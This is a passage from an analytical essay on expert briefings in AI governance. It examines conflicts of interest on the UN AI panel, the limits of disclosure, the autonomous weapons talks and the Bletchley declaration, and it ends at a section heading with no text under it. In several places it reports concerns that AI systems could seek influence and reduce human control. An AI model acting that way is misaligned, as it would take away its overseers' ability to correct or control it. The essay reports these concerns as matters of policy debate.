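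Kahl and the Panel's critics can both be right, because he describes what members told the UN, while the critics describe what the UN made public. The report doesn't list members' interests or recusals, so a delegate has to trust that the UN asked the right questions and acted on the answers.

### The £720,000 contract with Mila

The funding of the International AI Safety Report is easier to trace, because British law requires the government to publish notices about large contracts. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), a notice of 23 April, states that the government needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the specialists who would write the next edition. Mila had helped to produce the first two versions. According to Kahl, the first reason for choosing it again was its "unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the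 Report".

Find Tender's *International Resource* (2025), the award notice on the government's procurement website, shows that the government decided on 19 May to pay Mila £720,000 without a competition (a "direct award"). The contract was to run from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026. The price works out at about £72,000 a month, enough for perhaps ten specialists, which doesn't look extravagant for a report of this size.

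A practical argument for the award was that Bengio chose the writers and had the last word on the text, so it would have been awkward for them to work for an organisation with no connection to him. But his position as chair also brought public money to the institute he had founded, and no other institute had the chance to offer to do the work for less.

The government assessed conflicts of interest, as the Procurement Act required. Kahl reports that a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment, or at least a summary. The minister answered that the law only requires confirmation that an assessment exists, so the public doesn't know what the government concluded.

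In October 2026 another question in the Lords concerned the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds research on keeping AI under control. Bengio sits on its advisory board, and the programme awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project he leads. The government replied that the board has no role in choosing which projects to fund, and that the grant goes to LawZero for staff costs and overheads, not to Bengio. It did not answer the part of the question about declarations of interest and recusals.

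By February 2026 the programme had £27 million and had funded 60 projects. If all of that went on grants, the average would be £450,000, and LawZero's grant would be about one and a half times that. This isn't suspicious in itself, since some research costs more. It is unclear whether board members influenced the programme in their own favour at an earlier stage. They "guide the direction and research focus" of the programme, so a member could make his own project a better fit without ever voting on it. The first call for proposals came out on the day the government announced the board, so its members may have had no say in that round, which the government could clarify in one sentence.

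The two awards total about £1.4 million for organisations that Bengio founded. Kahl mainly argues that different officials checked each decision separately and nobody seems to have looked at them together. He asks each institution to consider an expert's other roles where they affect its own work. For the UN, that would include LawZero's British grant, which probably runs well into Bengio's term as co-chair. Britain told the General Assembly in February that trust in the Panel's independence was essential, so it has good reason to publish the details.

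### Why disclosure may not be enough

Most proposals for dealing with these conflicts begin with disclosure, on the assumption that people who know about an adviser's interest will discount the advice. The best-known experiment on this found that they do discount it, but not enough.

For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each estimator received advice from another student who had looked more closely. The researchers paid some advisers according to how accurate the estimator's estimate was, and others according to how high it was. When advisers earned more from high estimates, the researchers told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

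| What the advisers earned money for | Advisers' average suggestion | Estimators' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the biased advisers exaggerate by another $4.00. The estimators became more sceptical, but the gap between suggestion and estimate grew by only $2.67, from $3.35 to $6.02. The estimates were therefore $1.33 higher than without disclosure, and the estimators earned less money.

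The researchers suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. Some may have expected the estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. Others may have felt no longer obliged to be honest once the estimators had fair warning.

The participants were students who guessed at coins and had little to lose by exaggerating. A think tank that exaggerates to a delegation in Geneva will meet the same people again next session, and a rival may correct it in the meantime. The effect on a professional briefer could therefore be smaller. No experiment seems to have tested this on diplomats.

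Later experiments also found conditions in which disclosure works better. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. When advisers had to disclose the conflict, more of them turned it down so that they could report having none. This is encouraging for think tanks, which can refuse a donation, but less useful for an employee of Google DeepMind, who would have to resign to avoid the conflict.

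Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because rejecting it would have looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party, or when people could decide in private. Diplomats are unusually careful not to give offence, so they may feel this pressure strongly. The organisers of a briefing could send out the funding information themselves a few days ahead, instead of leaving the speaker to announce it in the room.

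For the July fact sheet, such a note could have read:

> The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum. One of its founders has invested in Anthropic, whose documents are the source for notes 4, 6 and 7.

The last sentence is the most useful because it shows delegates which claims to check. Delegates who know only that a briefing comes from an organisation with a stake in the issue can do little except distrust all of it slightly, which is roughly what the students did.

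### How other scientific bodies handle conflicts

Tucker and colleagues compare three international bodies that require experts to declare their interests. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before its meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its experts' declarations confidential.

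The IPCC keeps most of its authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures secret, but its system is strict. Before authors can start work, they have to fill in a form about their employment, consulting, research funding, investments, patents and unpaid positions, and say who pays for their travel. The bureau of their working group then decides whether any conflict can be resolved, for example by having the author sell shares or withdraw from certain decisions. Difficult cases go to a committee that includes two outside members with legal expertise. The committee may make an exception for an author who has an unresolvable conflict but offers something nobody else can, and it then has to publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception. The secretariat destroys the other forms five years after the assessment ends.

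The IPCC's policy covers only current interests, so a scientist who left an AI company last month and sold their shares would have nothing to declare. The World Health Organization asks about the past four years.

| Body | Who can see the declarations | Whether a current employee of an affected company can be a member |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone | No |
| World Health Organization | Its staff, with a public summary of relevant interests | Case by case |
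| IPCC | The reviewing bodies | Yes, if the conflict can be resolved or the committee publishes an exception |
| EU scientific panel under the AI Act | Varies | No |
| UN Scientific Panel | The UN | Yes |

The fourth body in the table, the EU's panel, is the closest comparison, since it also deals with AI. Bengio sits on both panels. The EU does not accept anyone who works for a provider of AI systems or has a contract with one, so Tadesse, Barral, Nickel and Savarese would all be ineligible. It also asks experts to declare the relevant interests of close family members as well as their own.

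One good argument against copying the EU is that the most competent people in a field often hold several positions, and a position that looks like a conflict may also bring knowledge that a panel needs. For this reason, IAP, a worldwide network of science academies, prefers to judge each case separately. The argument is especially strong in AI, where companies build the most advanced systems, keep most of the data about them, and fund much of the academic research. Excluding company staff would deprive the Panel of some of its best-informed members without making its professors independent of industry.

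A compromise would be to let company employees answer the Panel's questions and comment on drafts, but keep them out of decisions on findings that affect their employers. The European Medicines Agency does something similar when it hears experts with direct interests as witnesses. For the Panel's other members, short declarations next to their biographies on the website would usually be enough.

Tucker and colleagues go further, proposing a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on recusal, a common fund so that no government's money pays for a particular report, and a separation between the scientists and the UN office that runs the secretariat. The committee is the most valuable proposal because it would have the power to act on what members disclose. A common fund would help less while only three governments and one foundation pay into it. The Panel would be safer with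 twenty small donors than with four large ones, even if each small donor knew exactly what its money had paid for.

### Telling influence from capture

A funder or employer influences a text when their money, knowledge or opinions change it. This happens all the time and often improves the text. Capture is worse. It means that the text serves the funder or employer against the evidence, and that nobody else involved is able to correct it. Four questions help to tell them apart:

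1. What would the funder or employer want the text to say?
2. Does it say that, or leave out what they would want left out?
3. If so, does independent evidence support it?
4. Could people with different interests have changed it?

The four members from American technology companies are a good test case. Their employers would presumably like governments to believe that AI is extremely capable, that its makers have the risks under control, and that the size of a few companies is not a concern.

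The Panel agrees with them only on the first point. It warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could "undermine democratic accountability". No company's lobbyist would have written that. Its first thematic brief examined an embarrassing failure at OpenAI, though this is weaker evidence, because Google and Meta compete with OpenAI. (Microsoft, on the other hand, owns a large share of it.)

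The brief's critics still think it suits the industry. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel treated a company's poor security and oversight as a mysterious property of AI agents, and so directed attention to technical fixes instead of legal liability. Like Salvaggio, they object to wording that makes AI the only actor, such as a sentence in which "agent activity" causes a piece of software to fail.

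The critics have a point about the language, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not excuse OpenAI. Its press release gives the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The brief attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices", as the critics' own quotation shows. It also describes civil liability as an established way to make those responsible pay for unsafe activity, although it dwells on the difficulties of applying liability to advanced AI. The choice of subject also has a simpler explanation than a wish to promote the models. The break-in was the most prominent AI incident of the summer, and world leaders were about to meet in New York.

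On the third question, the claim that AI has become far more capable doesn't depend on the companies' word, because METR and Epoch AI have found the same in their own tests. The cybersecurity box is more doubtful if, as the blogger complains, it relies on Anthropic and a partner. But none of the four works for Anthropic, though Google is a large investor in it. The Panel more likely used Anthropic's documents because Anthropic had the results.

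On the fourth question, a few people can shape a report that 40 have to finish in four months, because whoever drafts a passage on a specialised subject may be the only one with time to check it. This is true even though the other 36 members could easily have outvoted the four.

The Panel members who work for AI companies, and those companies' published results, probably influenced the Panel, but there is little sign that the companies captured it. To check, a delegate could ask the co-chairs which members took no part in which findings because of their jobs. If no member from Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft had to sit out the discussion of large AI companies' power, the UN's conflict-of-interest rules are weaker than they appear.

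## Testing whether briefings changed positions in the autonomous weapons talks

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are the best place to test whether briefings change what states will agree to. Campaign groups and think tanks have given delegates papers with known dates since 2013, and states have made many of their replies in public. There is also an outcome to explain, because a Review Conference of the treaty's members had to decide in November 2026 whether to negotiate binding rules.

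### A method and three verdicts

To find out whether a briefing affected a state, a researcher can take four steps:

1. Record what the state would accept, propose or refuse before the briefing, and again afterwards.
2. Look for the briefing's wording or reasoning in the state's later statements. An unusual phrase is better evidence than a common one.
3. Check the dates. A state that said the same thing a month before the briefing didn't learn it there.
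4. Weigh the rival causes, such as the state's military and commercial interests, its allies' positions, a war or a change of government.

The evidence can then support one or more of these verdicts:

| Verdict | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Wording adopted | The state starts to use a distinctive phrase from the briefing |
| Reasoning adopted | The state gives the briefing's argument as its own, or supports rules that follow from it |
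| Position changed | The state accepts or refuses something new, and the rival causes don't explain this better than the briefing does |

A state can adopt a phrase and reject the reasoning behind it, sometimes on purpose. The method also misses some influence. If a briefing persuades a delegate who then fails to persuade officials in the capital, the state's public statements will not change.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

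The US and British governments were already talking about human control when the campaigners arrived. In November 2012 a US Defense Department directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On 26 March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control".

The British campaign group Article 36 replied the next month in *Killer Robots* (2013). It welcomed the promise but pointed to a 2011 note in which the Ministry of Defence had taken a different position. According to the note, an aircraft that fired on the basis of its own sensors would be "entirely legal" if its software could apply the law of armed conflict. Article 36 therefore asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". That would require a person to have adequate information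 about the target and its surroundings, take a positive action to start each attack, and be accountable for the outcome.

The words "human control" therefore can't show that the group influenced anyone. "Meaningful" and "individual attacks" can.

That November, the members of the weapons convention agreed to hold a first informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Delegates had a memo from the campaigners, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), which called meaningful human control the "key question". It gave the example of a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. That person is part of the process but has no idea what the weapon is about to hit.

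The phrase spread quickly. At the first expert meeting, in May 2014, many states welcomed it as a useful basis for discussion and others wanted more study, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. UNIDIR saw an advantage in the phrase because governments could discuss it whatever their technical knowledge. It also noticed that people were already leaving out "over individual attacks", without which the phrase could mean control over a whole weapon system or over some of its functions.

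These early papers were not independent of each other. UNIDIR thanked Richard Moyes of Article 36 for contributing to a meeting on meaningful human control, and the Dutch and Swiss governments funded the project. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016), a background paper for the third expert meeting, drew on work funded by a grant from the Future of Life Institute. In May 2014, the Red Cross asked for human control over weapons' "critical functions", which include selecting and attacking targets, without calling that control "meaningful".

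### The 2015 primer

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, tried to give the phrase a definition that armed forces could accept. They worked with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the MacArthur Foundation funded the project. They credited Article 36 with the phrase but warned that without a clear definition it might be "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Their own definition has three components:

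- People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control.

This definition is looser than the one Article 36 wanted. Horowitz and Scharre reasoned that a definition has to fit weapons that armies already use without controversy. At least 30 countries had automatic defences that shoot down incoming rockets or missiles while a person supervises, without anyone approving each shot. They counted this as meaningful control. They also rejected a demand from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, that someone must always be able to call off an attack, because people have always used weapons they can't call back, such as thrown rocks.

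The argument about rocks is a good one, but a rock, unlike an autonomous weapon, doesn't choose its target. Treating current practice as the standard also assumes that current practice is acceptable. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that the automatic defences had existed for decades "without raising significant questions" about their legality or appropriateness, but one of their footnotes describes how an American Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a 2021 study of air defence systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts concluded instead that automation had already left many operators with too little time and understanding to exercise real control.

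A month after the first paper, Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) put the definition into *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, a four-page primer for delegates to the second expert meeting. The primer states as fact that "there are three essential components of meaningful human control" and lists them. It refers readers to the March paper for more information, but it doesn't explain that the components were the writers' own proposal or that the inventors of the phrase wanted more. A delegate who read only the primer could easily have taken one side's proposal for the settled meaning. The think tank was more careful at the meeting itself. In its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), CNAS presented the components as its own finding about today's weapons and took no side on whether states should adopt the concept.

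The primer's biographies also left out that Scharre had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive. The directive already called for realistic testing and trained operators, so when the United States later asked for these things, it was repeating its own policy. US policy probably influenced the primer, rather than the reverse.

### Which states took up the phrase

According to CNAS, by April 2015 many countries supported meaningful human control, others wanted to explore the idea, and others found it "vague and unhelpful".

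The Netherlands is the clearest case of a state that adopted "meaningful human control". In October 2015 two Dutch government advisory bodies published a report with "the need for meaningful human control" in its title, and the government accepted the principle the following year. The phrase is distinctive and the dates are in the right order, so the evidence supports "wording adopted". "Reasoning adopted" is also fair, because the advisers set out the argument and the government agreed with it. But the government did not support a ban, and the Netherlands had helped to pay for UNIDIR's 2014 paper, so it did not need a campaign group to get it interested.

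American delegates objected that "meaningful human control" covered too little of what people do when they design, test and use a weapon, and kept to the Pentagon directive's wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Israel pointed out that even supporters of the phrase disagreed about its meaning, and some scholars who favour the concept admit this. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that international consensus extends only to the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force.

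Britain took its own position in 2022, declaring that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable, as UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* reports.

By the autumn of 2026, several states with opposite positions on a treaty were using similar words:

| State | What it says about people's role | New binding rules | Effect of the campaign's phrase |
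|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Humans "must always remain in control" | Wants them | Reasoning adopted |
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Leaves the question open | Reasoning partly adopted |
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Opposes them | None visible |
| Russia | Human control, in whatever form each state chooses | Opposes them | None visible |
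| Turkey | "Control and human judgment", as long as this sets no new legal standard | Opposes them | None visible |

The Austrian and Russian statements come from the United Nations' automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia's delegate said Russia saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, then called human control "an important element" in complying with the law. A researcher who searched only for "human control" would have wrongly concluded that Russia had changed its position.

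Turkey made its reservations in the last hours before the group of experts adopted its report, according to another United Nations transcript. Its delegate accepted the text on the understanding that control did not have to be constant or direct and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

### What reached the chair's draft

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) from 2024 to 2026. The group worked on a "rolling text", which he revised as talks went on. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and does not use the word "meaningful".

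Each part of that formula resembles earlier wording. "Context-appropriate" matches Britain's 2022 policy, "judgement" matches the American directive, and Britain, the Red Cross and the campaigners had all used "control". No published record seems to explain how the chair arrived at the formula, but a chair who needs consensus has good reason to include wording from each camp.

The practical measures in the draft are more informative than the formula:

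| Measure | Briefing that had suggested it | Older government source |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how long and over what area a weapon operates | Article 36 in 2013, UNIDIR in 2014 | Time limits in the US directive and in a 1907 treaty on sea mines |
| A limit on the number of attacks a weapon makes by itself | Article 36 in 2013, in a stricter form | None found |
| A way to switch the weapon off, or self-destruction | International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2014, in a stricter form | Deactivation procedures in the US directive |
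| Realistic tests and trained operators | Horowitz and Scharre in 2015 | US directive |
| A human action to start each attack | Article 36 in 2013 | Not in the draft |

The draft as a whole seems to fit "reasoning partly adopted". In 2013 Article 36 asked delegates to examine where, for how long and against what a weapon may operate alone, and twelve years later the draft included answers to those questions. But the older sources make it hard to tell how much the campaigners influenced those answers. The group's most distinctive demand also failed, since the draft limits "the number of engagements" a weapon can undertake autonomously, which implies that it may undertake several.

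Campaigners could still comment on the drafting. In January 2026 the chair held an online consultation for observers, including civil society groups, and introduced the latest changes (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) supported the paragraph on human judgement and control and its practical measures. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it.

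The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after changes in the final week. Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of last-minute changes by a few delegations, some of them fundamental. The formula itself seems to have changed. Both the chair and Turkey's delegate now spoke of "control and human judgment", dropping "context-appropriate" and applying "human" only to "judgment". Read literally, this allows a machine to exercise the control. States that want a strict rule will presumably say that the meaning is the same as before.

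### Whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Much of the technical argument in Geneva has been about whether a machine could meet these requirements.

At the first expert meeting, in May 2014, two roboticists debated autonomous weapons in front of delegates. Noel Sharkey argued that nobody could guarantee the weapons would comply with the law. Ronald Arkin replied that machines might eventually do better than soldiers in some situations, because they don't panic or take revenge. This was a fairer way to present experts than the Security Council has used, since each could answer the other. But they could both have been right, because Arkin was talking about what research might achieve and Sharkey mostly about what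 existed.

Briefers had no field test to settle how well machines could recognise objects, so the most relevant results came from ordinary photographs. In early 2015 Microsoft researchers reported that their software mislabelled 4.9% of the images in a standard test with 1,000 categories, compared with 5.1% for a person who had practised. Other researchers had already found that changes too small for people to notice could make such software mislabel a picture. A briefer could have used the first result to argue that machines recognise images as well as people do, and the second to argue that they are easily fooled.

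Some of what delegates read went further than the evidence, in both directions:

- Article 36 warned in 2013 that a shell that searches for targets by itself could mistake a tractor, a lorry or a school bus for an armoured vehicle because of the engine's heat. It gave no error rate. The two shells it named combine heat sensors with other sensors, such as radar or a laser, so the example makes them sound cruder than they are. The manufacturers' claims were no easier to check.
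- Scharre and colleagues told delegates in 2015 that autonomous systems "will follow their programming every time". This is true of a simple autopilot but misleading for software that learns from examples, because its programmers may not know what it has learned. The primer did add that such systems may cope badly with new situations.
- Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memo to delegates, cited AI experts who thought fully autonomous weapons possible within "years, not decades". By November 2026 activists said that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflicts, though not widely. The forecast has held up fairly well, but it did not specify how good the weapons would be at telling people apart.

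The Ministry of Defence made the boldest forecast, expecting in 2011 that the AI needed to handle distinction and proportionality would be available in "less than 15 years", or by 2026. Software now recognises objects far better than it did then, and could probably spot a uniform at dusk more reliably than a frightened soldier. But it would also have to judge what people are doing, because a surrendering soldier is no longer a lawful target and a civilian firing a rifle may be one. No public test seems to have measured this in battle conditions. Nobody can score the forecast, because the ministry did not say what would count as success.

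Claims about limits and claims about progress have each served both sides:

| Claim | Used for new rules | Used against new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can't do this yet | They will kill civilians, so states should ban them | The weapons hardly exist, so rules would be premature |
| Machines are improving fast | There is little time left to act | They will be more precise than people, so rules would cost lives |

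Russia has used both arguments in the right-hand column. In a 2017 working paper, it called the lack of working examples a main problem for the discussion. In September 2026, its delegate said that Russia could "already at this stage" see big advantages in the weapons and that they could reduce harm in war. The delegate could still accurately say "Our position remains unchanged," even though Russia's account of the technology had reversed.

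Campaigners took a risk by basing their case on machines' limits, because that case weakens as machines improve. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer therefore advised them in 2019 to put human dignity first. If it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill someone, it is still wrong when the machine never makes a mistake. Article 36 had argued something similar from the beginning, objecting that judgements about proportionality are moral choices, which software can't "solve". Because these arguments don't depend on how well machines perform, technical briefings have much less bearing on them. Scharre and colleagues disputed the dignity argument, telling delegates that the law gives combatants no right to a dignified death.

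### "Slaughterbots"

The best-known piece of persuasion in these talks was "Slaughterbots", a seven-minute film that the Future of Life Institute made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an alliance that includes Article 36, showed it to delegates in Geneva in November 2017, during the first session of the Group of Governmental Experts. In the film, a businessman presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. Russell appears at the end to say that the film shows what would happen if people combined and miniaturised existing technologies.

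Scharre criticised the film in *IEEE Spectrum* a month later. He accepted that someone could build a small drone that attacks by itself, but he doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones to kill civilians or that terrorists could get them in large numbers. He also thought the film ignored defences, some as simple as chicken wire, and argued that a treaty would not stop terrorists. Russell and three colleagues replied that terrorists would be most likely to get the drones if arms manufacturers produced them by the million, and that a ban would prevent this.

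Scharre was right that the film ran several claims together. It was easy to check that the parts existed, but the claim that anyone would assemble them into a cheap weapon of mass killing was a forecast about governments, factories and defences, and Russell's expertise in AI covered little of it. A viewer would have had trouble telling the two claims apart. The war in Ukraine has since shown that small, cheap drones can kill on a huge scale, which counts against the idea that defences would make them harmless, although armies do hang nets over roads as a defence.

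The film had no obvious effect on positions. By the campaign's count, five states joined the call for a ban at each of the two meetings in 2016. Three joined at the November meeting where delegates saw the film, and four at the next meeting, in April 2018. One of those four was China, which wanted to ban the use of the weapons but not their development. Most delegations had presumably written their November statements before they saw the film. The film may have had more effect on public attention, which these numbers don't measure.

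### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had grown by the time the convention's 128 members met. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70. Halfway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Supporting a binding instrument is different from being ready to negotiate on the chair's text, so the jump from 70 to 98 doesn't mean that 28 states changed their minds in three months.

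States arrived with very different proposals. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describe them and the result:

| Proposal | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing without human control |
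| The conference chair | Negotiate a binding protocol within two years |
| France, Germany and the United Kingdom | Negotiate an instrument that might or might not be binding |
| United States | Talk for five years about a non-binding agreement |
| **Result on 21 November** | "Elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules |

The resulting text uses the chair's timetable, with wording roughly as vague as the European countries'. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Because the convention decides by consensus, the text shows what the least willing states would accept, but it can't show whether briefings had changed the positions of the other hundred or so.

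### Whether interests explain it better

There is a strong case that states' interests, rather than their beliefs about the technology, explain their positions. The United States, Russia and Israel develop or make these weapons, and all three oppose binding rules. Klare reports that the United States also rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council in 2025, so its resistance in Geneva may have little to do with what its diplomats were told about sensors. Turkey, a major exporter of drones, was unusually open about its interests. Its delegate asked the United Nations to record that nothing in the experts' report should affect states' industrial activities or require them to share source code or training data. Russia's position did not change when its belief about the technology did, which suggests that the belief was not driving the position.

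Scholars of the campaign have also stressed how much autonomous weapons differ from the weapons that earlier campaigns got banned. Rosert and Sauer argued in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that the campaigners had copied the methods used against landmines and blinding lasers. Those were identifiable objects that caused injuries people could picture, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, and armed forces expect a great deal from it. On this view, even an excellent briefing would have had trouble changing the largest powers' positions.

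Interests don't explain everything, though. Britain, France and Germany all have large arms industries, yet they proposed to negotiate. Britain is the most interesting case because its earlier position is on record. In March 2013 its government considered existing law sufficient and had no plans to call for a ban. In 2022 it accepted that some autonomous weapons would be unacceptable, and in 2026 it was willing to negotiate an instrument that might be binding. Its position had moved in the direction that Article 36 had asked for.

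But over those thirteen years, Britain also changed its governing party, saw drones transform the war in Ukraine and coordinated its policy with France and Germany. Any of these could explain the change at least as well as a campaign group's paper. Britain also never adopted the word "meaningful", although it was the first government that Article 36 asked to do so. The evidence supports the claim that Britain adopted part of the paper's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the paper changed Britain's position.

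The growth in support among smaller states is harder to explain by their arms industries, since most have little to lose from a ban. Briefings may have helped, because a ministry with one disarmament diplomat is more likely to take its arguments from outside. But many of these states may always have been sympathetic and only said so later, or they may have followed their neighbours. The UN Secretary-General had also set 2026 as the deadline for action. Bhila's interviews suggest another cause. Some small states held back on weapons to protect their trade relations, and could have come forward when that pressure eased.

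Separating these causes would require knowing what each government thought before its delegates read anything, and which delegates read what. Nobody seems to have collected this information in 2014. The new mandate runs until 2028, so an organisation that plans to brief delegates could still ask them for their government's position first, then brief half of the missions a few months before the others.

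## Testing whether briefings changed positions at AI summits and the UN

The talks on autonomous weapons have lasted more than a decade, so a phrase from a campaign group's paper had years to reach a minister's speech. Briefings for the AI summits and the UN have usually had days:

| Briefing | Published | Meeting | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK paper on frontier AI | 26 October 2023 | Bletchley summit, 1 November | 6 days |
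| International AI Safety Report | January 2025 | Paris summit, 10 February | About two weeks |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration, 18–19 February | About two weeks |
| UN Scientific Panel's report | 1 July 2026 | Global Dialogue, 6 July | 5 days |
| UN Scientific Panel's first brief | 21 September 2026 | Security Council, 23 September | 2 days |

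A briefing published just before a meeting attracts attention, but diplomats try to settle a joint statement before their ministers arrive. To apply the three verdicts from the weapons talks (wording adopted, reasoning adopted, position changed), a researcher therefore needs to know what was in the draft before the briefing appeared.

### The frontier AI paper and the Bletchley Declaration

The UK government's *Frontier AI* is a discussion paper on what the most advanced general-purpose models could do in 2023 and the risks they might pose. It describes models that wrote working code and did well in school exams, and agents that struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops. It says progress will probably stay rapid for several more years. It groups the risks into harm to society, misuse and loss of control. It says many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, and calls a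 catastrophe of this kind "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

The UK government announced in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* that the paper would inform the discussions at Bletchley the following week. Six days after the paper came out, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

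The dates weaken the case that this briefing succeeded. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, quoted nearly the same sentence from a draft dated 16 October, and officials wanted to settle the final wording by 25 October, the day before the paper came out. The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) also quotes the draft, but relies on the same leak to Bloomberg. According to *On the UK Summit*, the prime minister's office had already listed a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI among its objectives on 10 September.

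The published paper therefore can't have given states the idea of catastrophic harm, although Britain may have shown them an earlier version. The wording of the three texts reveals more:

| Subject | Draft, 16 October | Paper, 26 October | Declaration, 1–2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | Some experts fear that future systems will do this, and others disagree | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
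| Worst outcome | "Significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "Potentially catastrophic consequences", which others dispute | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Prediction | Capabilities "not fully understood" | Nobody can reliably predict which new capabilities a model will gain | Capabilities "not fully understood" and "therefore hard to predict" |

The phrase about influence and human control is the most distinctive one that the draft and the paper share. Both texts are British, so one was probably a source for the other. The negotiators removed the shared phrase and replaced "dangerous" with "significant" in one place and "harmful" in another. States were evidently willing to sign a warning about catastrophe, but not a description of AI systems that seek power.

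The paper may still have had an effect. A delegate who read it learned that experts disagreed about whether AI would try to reduce human control, and could have used that as a reason to delete the phrase. The briefing would then have influenced the text, but a search for shared wording would have counted it as a failure because its own words were removed. It is equally possible that the negotiators deleted the phrase before the paper appeared.

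Two changes brought the declaration closer to the paper. The negotiators added that capabilities are hard to predict, and they named disinformation alongside cybersecurity and biotechnology, the two areas that Milligan and Deutsch mention in their account of the draft. Both ideas were common in 2023, so neither change is good evidence of influence.

The two texts match most closely in their definition of frontier AI, where both refer to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The paper gives this definition "for the purposes of the Summit", so the organisers probably supplied it for both documents. It is fair to record "wording adopted" for the countries that signed, as long as the wording is attributed to the host's preparations in general and not to this paper.

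The declaration did not include the paper's uncertainty. States agreed there was "potential" for catastrophe but did not say how likely it was or mention that experts disagreed.

There is little sign that anyone's position changed. The European Commission already wanted countries to work together on the safety of frontier AI, with attention to cyberattacks and loss of control. Britain wanted to present itself as a leader in the field, and Sunak told his cabinet that it was the third most advanced country in AI. The other countries gave up little by signing because the declaration contained no binding rules. The summit's most lasting result was another briefing, the International AI Safety Report, which Bommasani traces to a decision made there. Britain had proposed that academics from different countries write a yearly review of the science.

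### The Safety Report in Paris and New Delhi

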